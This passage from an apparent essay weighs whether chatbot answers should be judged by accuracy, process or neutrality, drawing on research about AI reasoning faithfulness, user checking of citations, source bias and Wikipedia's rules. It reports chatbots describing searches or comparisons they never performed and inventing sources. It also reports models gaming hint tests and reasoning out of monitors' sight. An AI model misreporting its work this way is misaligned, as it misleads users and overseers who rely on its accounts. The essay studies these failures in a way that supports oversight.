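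Models can't earn such rewards as easily with a stock phrase, but training on a test still makes the test less informative. Zaman and Srivastava argue that models trained to mention hints may learn to do so without becoming any more faithful about the other things that influenced them. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training.

### Logs, repetition and looking inside the model

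The simplest remedy is to check a log of what the model did instead of relying on its own description. The software that carries out a chatbot's searches can record each query, the pages that came back and the time, and the model has no part in writing that record. If a summary describes a comparison of two lists but the log shows that the chatbot opened only one, the summary is false. A log would also catch invented searches and sources. But as the research on tool-call hacking shows, it can establish only that a page was available, not that the answer depended on it.

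The second remedy is repetition. Asking the same chatbot the same question again shows whether its answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected far more responses from the more faithful models, about 76 percent of the contradictory pairs remained, so most of the contradictions were systematic rather than random. Repetition reveals more if something changes between runs, such as a document or the order of a question. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a more precise version, in which researchers restart a model's reasoning from different points to find where a hint begins to affect the answer. This could distinguish a single bad step from a slight bias that builds up throughout the reasoning.

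Repeating the work is most valuable when it starts from the evidence instead of the question. If a resident compares the two lists of sites herself and finds nine missing, it hardly matters how the chatbot got its answer, because her check replaces its account. For claims like this one, a process standard can allow some unfaithful reasoning as long as the record lets people redo the work. Redoing the work helps much less when the doubt is about choices, such as why the chatbot searched for one thing and not another, or gave the mayor's explanation so little weight. A second person might choose differently, but that would not show why the chatbot chose as it did.

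The third remedy is to examine the computation itself. A language model processes text through many layers of numerical activity, and *interpretability* researchers try to work out what that activity represents. One tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model is using partway through, before it writes anything. If the lens read out "professor" while a model produced an answer whose reasoning never mentioned one, that would be evidence of an unreported influence. The readings are noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the tool mostly by discarding the groups of activity that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words, and they asked readers to treat the result as preliminary. A list of concepts also does not explain how they combined to produce an answer.

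On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to fully understand how models work to research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. The Anthropic team has found it more practical to translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

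Lindsey also said the tools are becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that people can learn less from the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Young found that the newer of his two DeepSeek models acknowledged hints more often than the older one, 89.9 percent against 74.8, which suggests some improvement. These findings are compatible, because a model may describe its written steps more honestly while writing down fewer of them.

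Outsiders currently cannot use these internal tools on the leading commercial models, because the companies do not release the models' inner workings. They have to rely on what the companies report, or on tests that only require asking a model questions and examining its answers.

### Whether people do any better

People also leave things out when they describe how they reached a conclusion. Journalists describing how they check stories probably remember the careful parts best, and scientific papers rarely include the experiments their authors abandoned. Ruiz's note on her methods would list her documents, but it might leave out the evening she spent on a theory about the mayor's brother-in-law. She might not know how far her dislike of the mayor made her persist. If the test is a complete and accurate report of everything that influenced the conclusion, both she and the chatbot fail it.

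The comparison holds for omissions like these, and it supports Kovach and Rosenstiel's demand for openness, which never depended on reporters understanding their own thinking. Evidence that others can test is also the safest basis for trusting a chatbot's answer.

The comparison between a reporter and a chatbot fails when they claim to have done particular things. If Ruiz writes that she called the laboratory, she remembers the call, the laboratory can confirm it, and she could lose her job for inventing it. A chatbot's summary may report a comparison that never happened simply because such sentences usually accompany good answers. The chatbot can't be fired, and its company can be held to account only if someone notices. A chatbot's faulty habit can also recur in millions of answers, whereas Ruiz's habits affect one newspaper.

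It is easier to test whether the chatbot relied on the laboratory reports than whether Ruiz did. Nobody can make Ruiz forget the reports and write her article again to see whether she would still blame the city. But a company can ask its chatbot the same question a thousand times with the reports and a thousand times without them, and count how often the answer changes.

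## Whether to judge AI answers by process, neutrality or accuracy

Even if a company ran that test and showed that its chatbot relies on the laboratory reports, someone could still ask why the process should matter more than the answer. For the lead in the water it hardly does, because another laboratory can test the water again. The case for judging by process is strongest on questions that no laboratory can settle. It goes roughly like this:

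1. On some disputed questions, evaluators cannot say which answer is true without taking a side.
2. People who disagree about the answer can agree more easily on rules of evidence.
3. Outsiders can inspect whether an answer followed the rules.
4. So on those questions, evaluators should judge an answer by whether it followed the rules.

### Questions that evaluators cannot settle

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If a chatbot predicts the weather on a given day next year, evaluators can compare the prediction with the usual weather. But if it says how minimum-wage laws affect unemployment, evaluators may not even know what probability to assign, because informed people reach opposite conclusions without making obvious mistakes. If evaluators marked one of those conclusions false, they would be taking a side in the dispute.

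Many disputed questions are not like this. Evans and colleagues treat a question as straightforward to settle if the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly agree, even if the investigation takes years of training. They note that powerful interests sometimes contest such questions anyway, as with evolution. The mayor's denials do not make the lead in Ruiz's city an open question either. If evaluators declined to judge whenever somebody objected, anyone could get a false answer excused by objecting.

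### Whether opponents agree on the rules

Some evidence suggests that people who disagree about an issue can still agree about how an AI system should handle it. For every dispute they tested, Stray and colleagues found at least one answer that won high approval from both sides. But the participants were judging whether an answer treated them fairly. The researchers didn't ask them which evidence should count, and they are likely to disagree about that.

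Under a typical rule of evidence, an AI system should prefer reliable news sources, but Americans disagree about which sources are reliable. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (2025), which covered 30 outlets, found that Republicans were much more likely to distrust than trust the main television networks, CNN, the public broadcasters PBS and NPR, and the *New York Times*, while Democrats were much more likely to trust than distrust them. The Associated Press (2025) reported that *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal* were the only outlets both groups trusted more than they distrusted. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2025* (2025), which covered 52 sources, likewise found common ground mainly on financial news. A chatbot that followed a list of approved outlets could therefore apply it consistently and still look partisan to many Americans.

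A developer might try to avoid this by telling the system to ignore who is speaking and judge every argument on its merits. The philosopher Michele Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that ignoring sources is "itself a substantive epistemic policy, not a neutral default". It is the right policy for a mathematical proof, because a reader can inspect the whole argument. But chatbots mostly deal in testimony, claims they cannot check directly, so it matters who is speaking and whether the statement goes against their interests. If Carla Brandt's department admitted that it had left out nine sites, the admission would be stronger evidence than the same statement from the residents' group, because the department had a reason to deny it. A system that ignored sources would give both statements the same weight.

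Current AI systems respond to sources, but not by any clear rule. In a preregistered test, Loi had AI models rate the strength of short arguments from 0 to 1, attributing the same argument to different sources. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the prompt named College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the same two names made almost no difference (0.74 and 0.72).

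Loi's earlier exploratory runs with Claude Sonnet 4 suggest how this can happen. The model rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing lower when it was attributed to a Social Democrat, because the position did not fit her party. It rated an argument for reforming the limit higher when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal strictness, because the position did not fit his record. Either inference can be sensible, but the model's answers did not include an explanation of when a surprising position should count for an argument and when against it. The runs tested several names in one conversation, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones.

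Loi would replace these habits with explicit norms that people can inspect and challenge. A norm passes his test if no one who wants inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. One norm is to give extra weight to statements that disadvantage the speaker, if the attribution is genuine and the disadvantage is real. Another is to separate questions that the models seem to have confused, such as whether Lindner really said this and whether the argument is good. Loi also warns that a system must base its expectations of what a group would normally say on the group's record, because stereotypes would lead it to discount some people unfairly.

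Loi accepts that two systems could follow all of these norms and reach different conclusions. Ruiz and an equally careful reporter could also disagree about whether to publish.

Opponents will still disagree about some rules of evidence, but they are more likely to accept rules that anyone can apply to a document, such as opening the original, quoting it in context and looking for evidence against the claim. Agreement is also easier before anyone knows which side a rule will hurt. Stray and colleagues defend their idea of neutrality partly with John Rawls's argument that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society, and this argument applies at least as well to rules of evidence. A mayor's supporter may want chatbots to ignore an anonymous insider who accuses the mayor this month, but a general rule would also require them to ignore one who accuses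 the mayor's opponent next month.

### Whether users check the evidence

An outsider can inspect some of the process behind an answer, especially if the company keeps a log of searches. However, the reasoning a chatbot displays may not be what produced the answer, and users of commercial chatbots mostly see only links, which they seldom open.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. This difference remained after the researchers controlled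 for search wording and differences between people, though they cannot prove that the summaries caused it.

A click rate of 1 percent would matter less for a newspaper than for a chatbot. If 20,000 people read Ruiz's article online and 1 percent open the laboratory reports, 200 people have checked her reporting, and a single complaint can get the article corrected for everyone. A chatbot may write a new answer for each person who asks. At the same rate, 99 answers in 100 go unchecked, and a user who finds a mistake corrects only the answer she received.

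Google's users may have been in a hurry. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, gave 12 students a reason to look at references by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students' click and hover rates for references still stayed below 25 percent for every system. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the one from Google's much larger sample.

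Whether people check an AI answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that got three right and three wrong. They could also look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. Only 1 percent of the non-AI pages people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to, so even those who checked mostly ignored its citations.

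Visiting more of these websites was not associated with better answers either. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results conflict or mislead, so the finding may understate how much checking helps on ordinary questions, but conflicting search results are normal on contested ones.

People check much more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two documents that opened within the same page. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, people clicked on outside links 10 to 28 percent of the time. Ordinary users would probably check less than these participants, who were doing a paid task with little else to look at. Participants still accepted the AI's verdict 36 percent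 of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73 percent when it was right. Those who trusted the system more used the evidence less, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

Among people who saw only the verdict and how certain the system was, 83 percent opened all the documents, but the share fell to 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that also got a written explanation. Some people may have reasonably decided that the explanation was enough. But if the explanation does not describe what the system did, people who rely on it instead of the documents skip the check that could have exposed the discrepancy.

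Enforcing a process standard therefore cannot be left to each user. Someone else has to take a sample of answers, open the sources and publish the results, as the broadcasters and NewsGuard did. Showing the relevant passage beside each claim would still help users who want to check.

### The case for accuracy

People who judge by accuracy can object that users want to know what is true, not how carefully the system worked. If a laboratory mixes up its water samples, a careful chatbot may tell a parent that water containing lead is safe, and the child will drink it. Approving that answer because the chatbot was careful seems to miss the reason the parent asked.

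An experiment on how chatbots present their answers gives this objection some support. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw links to sources or a statement of the chatbot's confidence, and others saw neither. These additions had small effects on trust, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a statement of confidence, trust then rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

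Before they learned this, however, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In the same group, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 out of 5 and of wrong answers 3.62. Answers labelled high-confidence also got 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence 3.62, although the researchers had assigned the labels without regard to accuracy, so the labels affected people's ratings as much as actual accuracy did. People cared about accuracy in the end, but they need somebody else to measure it.

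An evaluator also has to know which procedures are good, and reliabilism suggests judging them by how often they lead to the truth. Suppose a company compares two procedures on 400 questions with known answers. A chatbot that requires two independent sources for each disputed fact gets 340 right, and one that accepts a single source gets 300. That is a good reason to prefer the first procedure on questions without known answers. If the two had scored the same, requiring a second source would be a ritual in Tuchman's sense, however rigorous it looked. On this view, a process standard is justified by the accuracy of the answers it produces.

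Relying on test results is risky if the questions are too easy. Few people try to mislead chatbots about the capital of Germany, but the Kalamazoo Beacon's operator built a site to influence what chatbots wrote about an election. A better test would use questions that were once disputed and have since been settled, and would give the chatbot only the evidence available during the dispute. Lippmann and Merz judged the *New York Times* in roughly this way. Newer models' training data may include the outcomes of old disputes, so testers would have to use events that happened after a model's training, or have the models make forecasts and wait for the results.

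Even a perfect record on facts would not justify a chatbot's choices of emphasis, such as Marsh's selection of five true readings, or help with the choice between pipes and schools. Evaluators can use accuracy to learn which factual methods work, but they need another standard when the disagreement is about what matters.

### The case for neutrality

Doyle, the columnist who detests the mayor, can be as unfair as he likes because readers know his views and can buy another paper. But an unelected company whose chatbot answers millions of people could move public opinion a little on every subject at once. Stray argues that accurate answers would not remove this power, because politics is also about who gets to decide which facts and arguments people hear.

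He cites an experiment by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues in early 2024, in which people discussed politics with language models. The researchers told the models to include their own "subjective thoughts" but did not tell them to persuade anyone. People of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. If ten million people vote and a fifth of them have such a conversation, a two-point shift is 40,000 votes, which is more than the winning margin in several close elections. The 40,000 figure is a rough upper limit, because people reported their intentions soon after the conversation and may have changed their minds again by election day. The experiment also used older models.

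Stray accepts that a chatbot may sometimes change people's minds. A developer could train one to have no effect on how people vote, but it would then have to hide good arguments or argue against them, since good arguments change minds. He thinks the shift towards Biden is acceptable if people heard better reasons, but not if the models left out important facts or views.

His deeper reason for neutrality is that people who disagree have equal dignity, even when their opinions are not equally good. A resident who wants the schools repaired first has the same right to influence the city's budget as one who wants new pipes, and a system that keeps presenting her reasons badly treats her as less of a citizen. This would be wrong even if the system favoured the better policy. Stray and colleagues add that neutrality helps a source keep the trust of both sides, and they prefer one source that everyone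 trusts to rival sources that are each trusted by only one side. They want people to have some widely used AI systems that are neutral, but they are not asking for every system to be.

This is a good argument about values and about what a system includes, but it does not support neutrality about whether the water contains lead. If a chatbot tells every resident that opinions differ on whether the water is safe, it is also using its influence, in favour of the mayor and against the laboratory reports. This false balance does more harm as the system reaches more people.

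Neutrality also depends on decisions about which positions to include. Stray would include only significant ones, meaning those that many people hold or that affect many people. He is undecided about whether a chatbot should give the best case for a flat Earth, since it would be tiresome to hedge on something so well established. Someone has to decide which positions are significant, and people whose views are narrowly excluded will not regard the result as neutral. In the most bitter disputes, people whose views are included may also object. Stray suggests that even the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20 percent of each side.

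### Three questions

The arguments for each standard rely on different examples, so the standards are easier to compare on the same questions. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether lead at the nine sites exceeded the legal limit, whether a higher minimum wage would lead to job losses, and whether the city should replace the pipes before it repairs the schools. For the last question, suppose everybody accepts the same figures for costs and health risks.

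| Answer | Accuracy | Process | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The laboratory reports show lead above the limit at all nine sites." | True | Passes, if the system opened the reports | A strict test marks it down for siding against the mayor |
| "The city says the water is safe, and residents disagree." | Nothing false, but no answer | Fails, because the reports were available | Passes |
| "A higher minimum wage does not reduce employment." | Nobody can say | Fails, because it overstates the evidence | Fails |
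| "In most places it does not seem to reduce employment much, but many people who know the evidence disagree." | Nobody can say | Passes, if the system looked for evidence on both sides | Doubtful, because it leans |
| "The city should replace the pipes first." | No verdict | No verdict on the choice | Fails |
| "The main reasons for the pipes are these, and for the schools these." | Applies only to the facts mentioned | Applies only to the facts mentioned | Passes, if both cases are fair |

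Accuracy and process favour the same answer to the question about lead, and only neutrality favours the worse one. For the question about the pipes, neutrality is the only standard that applies to the choice itself.

The minimum wage, one of Evans and colleagues' examples, is the hard case. They would count the confident denial as a negligent falsehood but permit the cautious version, which is close to their own wording. They would presumably also permit an equally cautious answer that leaned towards job losses. Two chatbots could therefore lean opposite ways and both meet this standard, as two careful economists could.

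A cautious answer, in this sense, encourages people to consult other sources. Attaching a probability does not in itself make an answer cautious. "The chance that jobs will fall is exactly 72 percent" is a confident claim, because it suggests that the estimate is reliable and that the listener need not look further. Evans and colleagues would even allow a system to doubt that the Earth is round if it made clear that nearly all scientists disagree, because a consensus is sometimes mistaken and somebody has to be able to challenge it.

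Companies might respond by putting caveats on everything, and people would soon ignore the caveats as they ignore terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that hedge only when necessary. A worse problem is that a system could lean the same way on a hundred disputed questions without breaking the rule, as long as it hedged each time. Evans and colleagues admit that caution may not protect some people from skilled deception, and suggest that a system might also have to state the consensus view whenever it departs from it. Goldfarb and colleagues have a related rule for the opposite trick, in which an answer slips in a one-sided view by calling a question complicated. Their experts require that the subject really be complicated.

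The resident may learn more if the chatbot does not give a verdict. Many smaller questions about the minimum wage have clear answers, such as what surveys of economists found or which arguments each side uses. Evans and colleagues compare a system that answers only these smaller questions to a knowledgeable journalist whom anyone can question. Such an answer can meet all three standards. The system could still choose surveys that favor one side, so evaluators would need to see which surveys it found but left out.

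The system must classify each question correctly, because treating the lead question like the pipes question produces false balance, and treating the minimum wage question like the lead question produces overconfidence. The expert standards in *NewsBench* (2026) also begin by sorting the user's question. Neutrality cannot guide the sorting, because whoever benefits from calling a question open will insist that it is. Accuracy cannot fully guide it either, because the sorting is meant to establish whether anyone knows the accurate answer. Evaluators can ask for the system's reasons. It should be able to produce the laboratory reports if it treats the lead question as settled, and competent studies that disagree if it treats the minimum wage question as open.

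### Wikipedia's two policies

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked for more than two decades under rules that combine process with neutrality. The *verifiability* policy requires that readers be able to check claims against reliable published sources. Editors may not add a fact without such a source, even if they are certain of it, and for years the policy summed this up as "verifiability, not truth". The *neutral point of view* policy requires articles to represent the significant views in those sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence.

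Wikipedia's verifiability policy limits what can enter an article, and its neutrality policy governs how much space that material gets and how editors word it. The idea of a flat Earth gets almost no space in the article on the Earth because reliable sources give it none. The neutrality policy weighs views by their standing in published sources, so it is less prone to false balance than Stray's maximum equal approval, which gives each group an equal say.

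The policies would give sensible results in Ruiz's city. An article about the water system could state the readings at the nine sites as fact, citing the Courier, and attribute Brandt's explanation to her. It would have to leave out the claim that she acted to help the mayor, since only an anonymous insider supports it. It could describe who wants what on the pipes and the schools, and why, but it could not recommend either.

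The same rules have a drawback that a newspaper does not face. Wikipedia forbids original research, so an editor who compared the two lists of sampling sites could not publish her result there until someone like Ruiz had reported it. Kovach and Rosenstiel tell reporters to rely on their own reporting, while Wikipedia tells its editors never to do so. Wikipedia's rule suits a chatbot better, but it leaves both Wikipedia and the chatbot dependent on newspapers that still send people to look. If the laboratory had mixed up its bottles, Wikipedia would repeat the error, with a citation, until a published source corrected it.

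The party divide over news outlets also affects Wikipedia, because its editors must decide which sources are reliable. In 2017 they judged the *Daily Mail*, a conservative British newspaper, generally unreliable. They may well have been right about its accuracy, but a reader who trusts the paper could follow every footnote in an article and still think the editors had settled the dispute by choosing the sources. Editors can at least defend such a decision by pointing to an outlet's record of errors, which again makes accuracy the test of the process.

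Wikipedia can function despite such disagreements partly because they happen in public. Evans and colleagues mention it as one model for an institution that evaluates AI statements, because its many contributors have varied expertise and can add new information quickly. They also want evaluators' judgements to be provisional, so that one early mistake does not permanently stop AI systems from repeating something true. An AI company could publish its rules for choosing sources, let people object to them, and record what it changed and why.

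Wikipedia's arguments over particular sentences would be harder to reproduce with a chatbot. Everyone who looks up the city's water on Wikipedia reads the same article. A resident who thinks a sentence is wrong can change it, and if another editor changes it back, the two can argue on a public page. If she tells a chatbot that it is wrong, it may agree with her, but her neighbour will still get the old answer.
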